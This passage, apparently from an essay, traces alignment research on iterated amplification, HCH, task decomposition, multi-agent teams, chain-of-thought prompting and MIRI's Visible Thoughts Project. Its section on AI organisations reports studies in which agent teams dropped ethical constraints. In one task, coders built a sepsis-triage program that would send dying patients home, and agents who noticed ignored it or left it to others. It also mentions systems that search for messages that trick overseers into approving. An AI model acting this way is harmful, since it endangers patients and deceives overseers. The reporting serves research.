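Some current training methods resemble the 2017 loop. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "long-to-short distillation", in which a smaller or faster model learns to imitate good solutions that a stronger model reached by reasoning at length. A simpler, older method is to generate many chains of thought, keep those that end in a correct answer and train on them. Ord described how developers might repeat such a step. They would start from a model like GPT-4o, let it reason at length as o1 does, train a new model to give the same final answers without the long reasoning, and then repeat the process with the new model. He was not at all sure it would work, because progress might soon stop or each new model might have to be much larger than the last.

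The three loops differ mainly in how they tell a good result from a bad one:

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification | Long reasoning, then distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improves on the model alone | A search through possible moves | A person who divides the question among copies | A long chain of thought, or many attempts |
| What counts as a good result | Winning under the rules of Go | Whatever the person concludes from the copies' answers | An answer that passes a check |
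| What the next model learns | The moves the search prefers | The combined answer | The successful reasoning, or just its answer |

A program usually does the check, either by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running the model's code to see if it works. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek trained R1's forerunner this way. Christiano's safety argument depends on each model copying a process that someone directed and endorsed. It doesn't carry over to this kind of training, because no person has to approve the reasoning, and a chain of thought can reach the right answer through reasoning that nobody would endorse.

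Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long taken part in these discussions, asked why AI companies rely on this kind of training and not on iterated amplification. It seemed to him that language models, even after training on nearly everything people have written, do not reason well enough for amplification to improve them indefinitely. He wondered whether this limitation was specific to language models or whether human reasoning shared it, in which case HCH would never have worked either. A third possibility was that no reasoner can improve without limit just by consulting itself.

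One reply partly blamed a flaw in language models that developers could fix, but argued that HCH has a deeper limit because reasoning cannot make up for missing evidence. Observing something is often far easier than working it out. In weather forecasting, for example, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast, however well anyone reasons about them. An automatic check brings in a little outside evidence, which a tree of Hughs relying only on their own knowledge lacks.

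According to the same reply, current practice uses more of Christiano's idea than the question suggested, because much of the recent gain comes from models taking a long time to figure something out and then being trained to figure it out faster. A rejoinder accepted this but added that a model needs some sense of which lines of thought are promising before it can find answers worth learning from. Checkable problems in mathematics and programming may give it that sense up to roughly the human range and a little beyond, but the method would then reach its own limits.

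Another participant asked how anyone would carry out amplification with language models. He suspected that reinforcement learning changes a model in much the same way as training on successful outputs. He also doubted HCH because a person who thinks about a question for longer builds up intuitions about it, and these are lost when people can pass on only text. The same objection applies to the 85 workers.

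None of these replies rests on an experiment comparing the two methods. A simpler explanation for the companies' choice is that mathematics and programming have plenty of checks that are easy to run. Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for questions without such checks. In their transport example, one could train a model on how the designs turned out, but each result would take ten years.

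## Whether hard thinking can be divided into small readable steps

Factored cognition, HCH and iterated amplification all assume that people who each see a small part of a problem can together do the work of someone who understands all of it. Yudkowsky doubted this, and in March 2018 he wrote his objections to Christiano's approach. MIRI published them with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

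### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky began with a point he expected Christiano to accept, that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He illustrated this with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese, so well that the room passes for a Chinese speaker. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese although the man does not. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man's taste in food has no influence on the order.

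Christiano once described to Yudkowsky how a very large system of workers might look in practice. Each worker lives for a single day and passes around the phone numbers of other workers, and nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps not unfair.

The next step in the argument is that an agent's good intentions apply only to what it understands. Kind people could carry out a computer program by hand, one symbol at a time, and their kindness would not change what the program did. Letting them break the rules when their conscience objected would not help, because none of them could tell whether a given symbol served a good or bad purpose.

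Yudkowsky then imagined copies of an agent who starts the day knowing arithmetic, can grasp algebra by evening, and then stops existing. He asked how such workers could ever understand enough to invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives without computing the full table of them. He chose this example because, although a second derivative can be explained as acceleration, he knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design.

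The only way he could see for the workers to succeed was to carry out the steps of some larger intelligent program that none of them understood, and he compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. The proposal therefore faced a dilemma, because workers who had to understand what they were doing would not get as far as Hessian-free optimization, and if they didn't understand it, their good intentions would not carry over to the result.

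Christiano replied that his case for safety had never been that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought a system acquires bad aims through particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could jointly carry out a harmful search, such as one for messages that trick them into approving, and that this would put him "back to square one". The remaining question was whether enough hard thinking can be divided up harmlessly. He called this a disagreement about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and suggested that the two of them find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and run the experiment. He thought such workers could do things that seemed harder to him than inventing Hessian-free optimization.

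Yudkowsky also argued that the method has a limit. Suppose a network plays Go slightly better the longer it runs, and someone repeatedly trains new networks to reach the results of the longer runs immediately. If the original network's judgement stops improving at some point, the procedure stops improving there too, because it has no outside measure of good play. Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected people, even people with little time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers.

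Yudkowsky and Christiano may have been closer on this than they seem. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. He objected to limiting each copy to one day, a limit that existed because nobody could collect enough training examples if each took a month of someone's time. He also understood that the early imitations would be less able than Christiano, and he doubted that any number of workers with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day could invent the wheel.

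### One long thinker and many short ones

The same question came up in later discussions of HCH. One critic saw no reason to expect a tree of short-lived workers to bring the same benefits as one person thinking for a long time. A defender answered with the example of searching for a house. Someone choosing among hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, could visit them one after another and compare safety, prices and walkability. She could also send out clones, each to look at a single feature of a single neighbourhood. Other clones would combine the findings for each neighbourhood, and the neighbourhoods would then be eliminated in pairwise comparisons until one was left.

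The critic replied that this assumes problems can be divided. Another participant agreed that this was the hope and that nobody knew whether it would hold. Defenders also retreated to the weaker claim that a very large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as one expert, which they thought was all that safety required. On this view, "a human thinking for a long time" was an aid to intuition, and nobody claimed that the tree is structured like such a person.

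House hunting is easy to divide because the buyer already knows what to ask, and the answer about one neighbourhood does not change the question about the next. Hessian-free optimization is hard to divide because someone has to learn the concepts before she can ask useful questions. House hunting has a little of this problem too. A buyer who has seen thirty neighbourhoods may discover that she cares about something that was not on her list, and a clone who sees only one neighbourhood cannot make that discovery.

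A related objection concerns insight that its owner cannot explain. Christiano assumed that HCH, given a moderately larger budget, could acquire all the knowledge contained in a computation of a certain size. A critic considered a theorem-proving program that reasoned as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did. HCH might have to work out how the program's intuition operates and then reproduce it in steps, and the critic thought the budget needed for this could easily grow much faster than the size of the program.

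Language models are an imperfect test of this. A model that starts on a subquestion with an empty context still has everything it learned in training, including calculus, unlike Yudkowsky's worker, who knows only arithmetic. Experiments with models can show whether hiding the rest of a problem helps or hurts an educated worker, but not whether uneducated workers would ever educate themselves.

### Subquestions in separate contexts, 2023

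*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen, Lanham and colleagues, reported an early controlled comparison from Anthropic. The team gave a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests. One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

With chain of thought, the model reasoned about the dog's weight and the size of the pouch in one text. With factored decomposition, it wrote subquestions, and separate calls answered each one without seeing the original question. One call received only the question of how big an average kangaroo pouch is. The model could then revise its remaining subquestions based on the answers, and finally answered the original question using all of them. An intermediate method, chain-of-thought decomposition, also used subquestions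 and answers but kept everything in one context.

The researchers measured faithfulness in three ways. They cut the reasoning short to see how much the answer depended on the missing part, and inserted mistakes to see how often the answer changed. They also added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer, to see how much accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy under misleading cues |
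|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions, no reasoning | 79.7 | – | – | −10.5 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6 | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8 | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 |

Separate contexts made the reasoning more faithful than chain of thought did, but the answers less accurate. Factored decomposition gained 2.1 points over answering without reasoning, a third of what chain of thought gained. On a set of elementary science questions it did worse than answering without reasoning, at 85.7 against 88.0 percent. Misleading cues had less effect because a call that doesn't include the user's suggestion can't be influenced by it. The model also relied more on its written steps, but this means that an error in one step does more harm to the answer.

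### A million moves without a mistake

Small steps have a different advantage when a task is long and every step must be right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had solved the puzzle reliably with five or six disks but failed completely as disks were added. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

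Their system made a separate call for every move. The call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the position it would lead to. Several calls voted on each move, and the system accepted a move once it was *k* votes ahead of any other. If one call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls agree on the same wrong move, which is the worst case, the right move wins with probability

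*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

Suppose *p* is 99.9 percent. Without voting, the system has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand moves and practically no chance of getting through a million. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, so the system finishes the million moves about 99.9 percent of the time.

The voting is affordable only because the steps are so small. If each call produced a long run of moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the length of the run. With one move per call, cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. The system also discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It solved the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1-mini, a small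 model that is not a reasoning model, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that this tests execution, not insight. They put the strategy into every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step. A short conventional program could also produce the moves. The result fits Yudkowsky's argument better than Christiano's hopes, because the model carried out a million steps by following a rule, without needing to see the puzzle as a whole, and the understanding came from whoever wrote the rule.

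Other work keeps the short contexts but lets the model do its own thinking. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) trains a model to reason in chunks. After each chunk, the system wipes the context and carries over only a short piece of text, such as the last few tokens. This is very close to what Ought called iteration, in which each worker leaves notes for a successor. Training a model to think for 94,000 tokens on average would take one Nvidia H100 chip an estimated 7 months, against 27 months if the context kept growing. Here hard thinking does pass through short carryovers of text, but in a sequence rather than a tree, and the model learns through training what to carry over.

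### Longer contexts and long texts

One practical reason for dividing tasks in 2021 and 2022, both in OpenAI's book summaries and in Ought's placebo program, was that models could read so little text at once. *Recursive Language Models* gives GPT-5's limit as 272,000 tokens and Gemini 3.1 Pro's as a million. A medical paper fits within either limit many times over, and most of the novels that OpenAI had to cut into sections would fit too, so a developer can now ask for a summary of either without dividing the text.

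But a model may not use a text well even when it fits in the context. Leading models can reliably find one phrase in more than a million tokens, but quality falls at much shorter lengths when the answer depends on nearly every line. *Recursive Language Models* proposes keeping the text out of the model's context. The system stores the text in a programming environment, and the model writes code to look at parts of it and to call further copies of a model on slices it chooses. The table shows GPT-5's scores alone and with this system, where GPT-5-mini did the delegated work.

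| Task | Length of input (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | Code, no calls to other copies | One level of calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several of 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Questions about a body of program code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Labelling every line and adding up the results | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
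| Comparing pairs of passages across the text | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the document questions, almost all the gain came from letting the model search with code, and helpers that saw only a slice added about three points. Helpers mattered far more on the last two tasks, which require reading every line. The inputs for both tasks would have fitted into GPT-5's context. Longer contexts therefore let a model take in such inputs whole, but on dense material a model that sees only a small part can still do better than one that sees everything. Adding levels did not help every model. The open model Qwen3-Coder fell from 48 to 26 percent on the labelling task when it moved from one level to two, because it often wrote faulty code and its errors spread through the calls.

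Irrelevant context can do harm even when the question itself is short. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared giving a model hard problems alone with giving it the same problems after a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays, and reported that the extra context shortens the model's reasoning. Ought's rule that a worker should see only what she needs therefore has some use here, though Ought adopted it for a different reason.

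*Recursive Language Models* also tests long reasoning on problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent of them alone and 50.6 percent with one level of recursive calls. Its chess score rose from 36.6 to 93.0 percent, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percent. With hints about how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6 percent and the mathematics score to 32.0 percent. The recursive version could also run code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the problems. The mathematics scores are still relevant to the 2018 dispute, because they suggest that the model had more trouble dividing the problems well than solving the parts.

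HCH now has a close counterpart in this literature. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that can write one special marker to open a call and another to return an answer, and each call reads only its own context. As in HCH, where Hugh could pass his question on forever, the definition gives no answer if the calls never return to the first one.

### Teams with the same budget

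In the MIRI exchange, Christiano said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a safe method, because less careful competitors would overtake it. Many comparisons that favour teams of models let the team write far more text than the single model. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave the team and the single model the same limit on thinking tokens.

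They also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single model to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single model has in view, and *M* the messages that members of a team pass to one another. Since the team computes *M* from *C*, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the original did:

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

The proof works because a thinker with the full context could write itself the same messages and then do exactly what the team does, so its best possible error rate is no higher than the team's. But this assumes an ideal reader. A real model may lose track of a long or messy context, and then a team might recover more from it than one model does.

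Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require chaining several facts, with four models from three families. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single model averaged 41.8 percent, a team that worked through a list of steps 37.9 percent, and a team that solved subtasks in parallel 36.9 percent. At 10,000 tokens the figures were 42.6, 38.7 and 39.9 percent. Designs in which every member worked on the full question, such as a debate, scored about 42 percent, which was better than the divided designs and nearly matched the single model. The teams beat the single model mainly at 100 tokens, which was too few for any useful reasoning.

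A closer analysis at 1,000 tokens compared the step-by-step team with the single model on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the single model was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes led it to the right answer but often led it away from the question. In 23 cases the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The team did clearly better only when the context was badly damaged, for instance when 70 percent of its words were replaced with random ones. The questions were short and factual, and the models had no tools, so the results are weak evidence about projects that take days.

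*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested more practical work. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same prompts, tools and computing, on six benchmarks that included web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. Teams gained the most on financial analysis, where a team with a coordinator performed 80.8 percent better than the single agent. On a planning task in a game, where each step depends on the state left by the previous one, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Using a team also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already solve more than about 45 percent of a task.

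Checking also mattered, since agents working separately with no review amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues built from these measurements explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, but it picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations. The results are much as the house example would suggest, because separate enquiries into a company's accounts resemble separate visits to neighbourhoods, whereas a plan in which each step depends on the one before does not.

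Even where the work divides well, coordination takes extra work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams of agents that build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams, while the total kept growing.

### Well-behaved agents in a careless team

Researchers can now also measure Yudkowsky's point about aligned parts and aligned wholes. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at keeping to ethical standards. The transcripts suggest that this was because the work was divided. Agents who reasoned about a narrow subproblem dropped the ethical constraints on the whole task,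 and agents who behaved well failed to correct those who did not.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in more detail. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The task tested which goal the agents would sacrifice, because they could not meet both. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, even a program that treated nobody by mistake would spend an average of $1,445 per patient to reach the safety goal.

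In one condition, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model, who shared a folder of files but could not write to one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. More capable models did not have larger gaps on every task, so a model's gap on one task is not a reliable guide to its gap on another. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

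Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Team members who did notice a problem were also more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each assume that somebody else will help. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than a team, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for testing, noticing and trying to fix the problem. The same behaviours appeared on the news task but explained the gap much less well.

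The teams improved when the manager both wrote a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change anybody's files. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, the combination of the document and the responsible coder brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The study covered only Claude models, and in ten consulting tasks most of the newer models showed small gaps.

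This is a milder failure than the one Yudkowsky described. He worried about a system that pursues something none of its members could understand, while any of these coders could have understood that the program would send dying patients home. Most of them never looked, and their training encourages them to keep to an assigned task. But the remedy amounts to giving one worker a view of the whole, which context-hiding decomposition takes away. Christiano accepted in 2018 that well-meaning workers are not enough, and these results suggest that a division of labour also needs someone responsible for the whole problem.

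### Even odds

In a 2023 discussion of agents built from language models, Christiano thought it 50 percent likely that context-hiding decomposition would clearly help models about as much as chain of thought does. He had no strong view about more complex decompositions unless context length was a serious limitation. His critic had been looking for a task on which handing subproblems to separate processes beat a good prompt, and knew of no uncontrived one. When another participant mentioned Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft using several separate components, the critic accepted it as a good example.

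The forecast has not come true for most tasks. In the 2023 comparison, splitting a question across separate contexts gave a third of the benefit of chain of thought, and Tran and Kiela found in 2026 that dividing a question usually made the answers slightly worse. Christiano's standard has also become harder to meet, because training has made chains of thought far more useful than the prompted ones of 2023.

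It has come true for tasks that require a model to work through a long and dense text. On pairwise comparisons, GPT-5 scored almost zero by default, 58 percent when it could write code and delegate slices of the text, and 76 percent with more levels of delegation, though code alone accounts for a good part of the gain. Christiano had himself named context length as the exception, but models start to struggle at lengths that fit easily in their context. Since he gave even odds and set no date, neither outcome would count heavily against him.

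## Step-by-step prompting and the Visible Thoughts Project, 2020 to 2022

The single models that performed comparably to teams that split up the work each wrote one long text and reread it as they went. None of the proposals described so far recommended this, although Christiano's 2017 sentence about a model that updates a workspace many times came close. The practice came mostly from people who wanted better answers to mathematics problems, and some of the first were players of an online game.

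*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) credits a team led by Ling with training a system from scratch in 2017 to write intermediate steps in ordinary language. That approach needs a large set of good written explanations, which are expensive to produce. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had only been trained to continue ordinary text, but anyone with access could test whether it would reason in steps by asking it to.

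### Players of AI Dungeon

WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* describes AI Dungeon, an adventure game that the Utah startup Latitude launched in December 2019. A player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a more powerful model, and some players began trying it on things other than stories.

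The writer Gwern Branwen has collected their results in an online list, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*. Its oldest examples are anonymous posts on the forum 4chan, including one in which a user got GPT-3 to work through arithmetic inside a story about a character from a visual novel. Next come two posts from 17 July 2020 by the Twitter user KaryoKleptid, one of which showed GPT-3 trying possible answers one after another, as a simple program would. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* (Andresen, 2026) dates the 4chan posts to late 2020, but their place in the list suggests July or earlier.

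Others found similar tricks that year. One user had GPT-3 add an internal monologue in parentheses. Zachary Robertson used a dialogue to lead it through mathematics problems step by step. His post, "You Can Probably Amplify GPT-3 Directly", used Christiano's word for making a system stronger. But in Robertson's method a person guided a single model, without a tree of copies.

### From anecdote to measurement

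In these demonstrations, someone usually had to guide the model through the problem. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that this was unnecessary. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of human problem-solving, so a general sentence should be enough to make it solve problems in the same way. They used "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

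Their explanation of why it should help is similar to Levy and colleagues' idea of a whiteboard. A model that has to answer in the first token has no "scratch space". Citing a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, they argued that any text after the answer can only rationalise it. To find out when the model had finished reasoning, they calculated after each token how likely the words "Thus, the correct answer is" were to come next. When that probability peaked, they inserted the words.

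Reynolds and McDonell gave an example in which they defined *f*(*x*) as *x* times *x* and asked GPT-3 for *f*(*f*(3)), which is 81. GPT-3 followed the suggestion to split the problem into steps and correctly wrote that *f*(3) is 9, but concluded that the answer was 27. They measured GPT-3's performance only on translation from French, so in February 2021 the case for step-by-step prompting still rested on examples.

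*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) reported measurements that December. The team, mostly at Google, mainly trained models to write intermediate steps into what they called a scratchpad. To teach a model to add 29 and 57, they wrote out the schoolbook method as training text: 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8, so the answer is 86. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while larger models with one did better than smaller ones.

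The same idea worked for predicting what a computer program will do. The model wrote down each line as it would run, with the value of every variable afterwards. On short artificial programs, this raised accuracy from 20 to 41.5 percent after training. With three examples in the prompt and no training, it raised accuracy from 11 to 26.5 percent, though Nye and colleagues marked the answers slightly more leniently in that case. On programs written by people, with only 374 tasks to learn from, the scratchpad scored 5 percent and direct answers scored 10 percent. The scratchpad's accuracy improved when the researchers added programs written by the model to the training data.

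Nye and colleagues gave two reasons for the scratchpad that apply equally to reasoning models. It lets a model spend more computation on harder problems, and people can read it to find out where the model went wrong. The researchers did this themselves to correct the format of the steps.

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues got large gains without further training by putting eight solved problems in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out in a few sentences. PaLM, then Google's largest model, solved 17.9 percent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when the examples gave only answers and 56.9 percent when they included the reasoning.

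They tested several explanations on another Google model. When the model wrote only a row of dots before answering, it did about as well as with no reasoning, so extra computation alone did not explain the improvement. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help, which counts against the idea that the examples merely reminded the model of useful knowledge. Several people wrote their own versions of the examples. All the versions worked on arithmetic, but scores on a coin-flip task ranged from 71 to nearly 100 percent depending on the writer.

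Prompting for steps did little to help models with much fewer than about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). These models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense, and often did worse than when they answered directly. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so the players of 2020 happened to have a large enough model.

In May 2022, Kojima's team removed the examples too. Their paper, *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, introduced the prompt "Let's think step by step". Adding that sentence alone brought significant gains on arithmetic, symbolic and logical problems, although it contains nothing about the problem, according to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024). Reynolds and McDonell had used almost the same sentence fifteen months earlier, but Kojima's team provided the evidence that it works across many tests. That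 December, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) described experiments on whether a model should reason in English or in the language of the question.

The academic record gives most of the credit to the research groups. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, names Nye's team as the originators of the scratchpad. That is fair for the training method and the first careful measurements. But GPT-3 users first observed, in 2020, that an ordinary language model answers better if it works through the problem in writing. Reynolds and McDonell deserve credit for writing this up and for seeing that one general sentence might be enough to prompt it.

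### Annotated stories

Alignment researchers took up the idea in 2021 for a different purpose. In November, the month before Nye and colleagues published, MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce visible thoughts would make them easier to understand, "and perhaps also more capable, though this is not the goal".

MIRI wanted human writers to produce stories in the style of AI Dungeon, in which a dungeon master describes a scene, a player types an action, and the dungeon master continues. The writers would also record the dungeon master's thoughts before each piece of the story. The people operating the system would see these thoughts, but the player would not.

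MIRI's sample is set at a magical academy that zombies are about to attack. The player, a new student, is walking to breakfast with a roommate called Lior when someone shouts in the distance, and the player asks what it was. In notes written before the reply, the dungeon master decides that the person shouting is Morven, an aggressive student of fire magic, who has just found a zombie and will try to burn it. Lior recognises the voice but knows nothing about the zombie, so he will worry that Morven is about to set something on fire. The player then sees text in which Lior says it sounds like Morven and hopes the academy won't burn down. A reader of the notes can tell why Lior says this, and that Morven has a good reason to shout that Lior doesn't know about.

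MIRI's guidelines for writers described Watsonian and Doylist thoughts, named after the narrator and the author of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Watsonian thoughts concern the world of the story, such as who can hear a shout. Doylist thoughts concern how to tell the story, such as whether the player needs a new clue. A third kind marked facts worth remembering, to keep details like a character's name or a sprained ankle consistent hundreds of steps later. An optional fourth kind showed the dungeon master noticing that the plot had reached a dead end and going back to rethink it.

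Each step would contain about 250 words of thought and 50 words of story, plus the player's short reply. A complete story, or run, would have about 1,000 steps and take a skilled author around two months. MIRI guessed it would need about 100 runs, or 30 million words and some 20 years of one author's work. It budgeted $1.2 million, with $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for whoever could organise the writing of a hundred more.

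The plan for training was to take a model like GPT-3 and teach it two tasks. Write *h* for the story so far, including the earlier thoughts, *t* for the author's next thought and *s* for the next piece of story. The first task is to predict *t* from *h*, and the second is to predict *s* from *h* and *t* together. Training would reduce

−log *p*(*t* | *h*) and −log *p*(*s* | *h*, *t*)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to what the author actually wrote. Each quantity shrinks as the model finds the author's words less surprising. When the trained model told a story, it would first write a thought and then continue the story from it. If the operators disliked where the plot was going, they could change the thought and see whether the story changed with it.

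Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the announcement, noted that many alignment proposals, including Christiano's, rely on an AI having thoughts that people can interpret, but wrote that he personally didn't "have much hope in plans such as these". He and Yudkowsky still wanted evidence about how far existing systems could be made to think in readable steps. They also hoped the prize would attract someone able to run a large project, because MIRI had more ideas for projects than people to lead them.

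Soares thought it plausible that training on the annotated stories would make models more capable, at first by helping them keep plots and facts consistent, and that the method might then generalise. MIRI's policy was to try such projects privately first, and it did so in mid-2021. But the work went too slowly, other groups were publishing related results, and the likely gain in capability seemed modest, so MIRI made the project public.

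Soares was right that written thoughts would make models more capable, but GPT-3 users had already been posting examples for more than a year. MIRI did anticipate some details of later designs. It wanted the thoughts in a separate channel that operators could read and users could not, which is roughly how OpenAI handled o1's raw chain of thought in 2024. The project's optional notes about dead ends resemble the places where DeepSeek's model interrupts itself and starts again, although MIRI expected writers to supply the notes, while DeepSeek's model developed this behavior during reinforcement learning.

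### Doubts about the plan, and its end

Readers of the announcement immediately questioned the length of the runs. One, who volunteered to help train the models, noted that each run would fill about 600 pages, far more than language models of the time could process at once, and argued that many short stories would be easier to commission and more varied. The reply was that long stories are easier to write per page, because an author who has a premise can keep going, but that MIRI would gladly pay proportionally for shorter ones.

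Another reader asked how the project related to Ought. In Ought's designs, the next step depends on the written thought, whereas a model might predict a dungeon master's thoughts and the story by unrelated means, in which case the thoughts would reveal nothing about the story. MIRI's training plan only partly answers this. The model receives *t* when it writes *s*, and training encourages it to use the thought because a good author's thought helps predict the next line. But the model also receives *h*, and could rely on that whenever the thought added little. MIRI intended to check this by editing the thoughts. The sample's writers had tried something similar on themselves by taking turns, so that nobody wrote both a thought and the text that followed from it. They noticed at once if a thought was too vague to guide the next person.

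A third suggestion was to start with mathematics before paying for tens of thousands of pages of fiction, because a program can write out the steps of a long division or a derivative at almost no cost. Nye and colleagues were doing much the same with long addition.

In January 2022, MIRI accepted its first partial run, 266 steps long, and agreed to pay $5,320 for it. The project fell far short of its planned size. MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes in March 2023 and offered new writers $10 a step, half the original rate. It stopped recruiting that October and closed the project in May 2024. MIRI had hoped to produce the dataset and find an organiser, but "Neither hope played out" (MIRI, 2024). The dataset was still not ready after two and a half years, and the field had moved on.

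### Imitating thoughts and asking for them

The field had moved on partly because models turned out to be able to write out their reasoning without a specially commissioned dataset. MIRI planned to commission about 100,000 annotated steps, whereas Wei's team needed eight worked examples and Kojima's team a single sentence. The models had already been trained on many explanations of how people got from a question to an answer, in textbooks, forums and elsewhere, as Reynolds and McDonell had seen in February 2021, months before MIRI's private attempt. MIRI had chosen fiction because language models were already good at it and because an introspective author can describe how she decides what happens next. Ordinary text contains far fewer such descriptions than solved mathematics problems, so prompting might not have produced what MIRI wanted.

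Nye and colleagues had trained models to imitate written steps with good results, but such training can only bring a model closer to the examples, and somebody has to produce them. In the models that followed, developers instead let a model write its own steps and rewarded it when the answer was right. A program can check the answer to an equation, but not whether Lior's remark was the best way to continue the story, so the method suited mathematics and programming much better than MIRI's dungeon stories. Three years after the announcement, one reader congratulated Soares on his guess about capability, citing o1 and DeepSeek's model, but doubted that these models had come from training on annotated texts.

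In 2022, a score of 57 percent on grade-school word problems was a striking result. At the start of 2025, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, models reasoned step by step only when prompted, but by the end of the year most new ones did so by default. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt.

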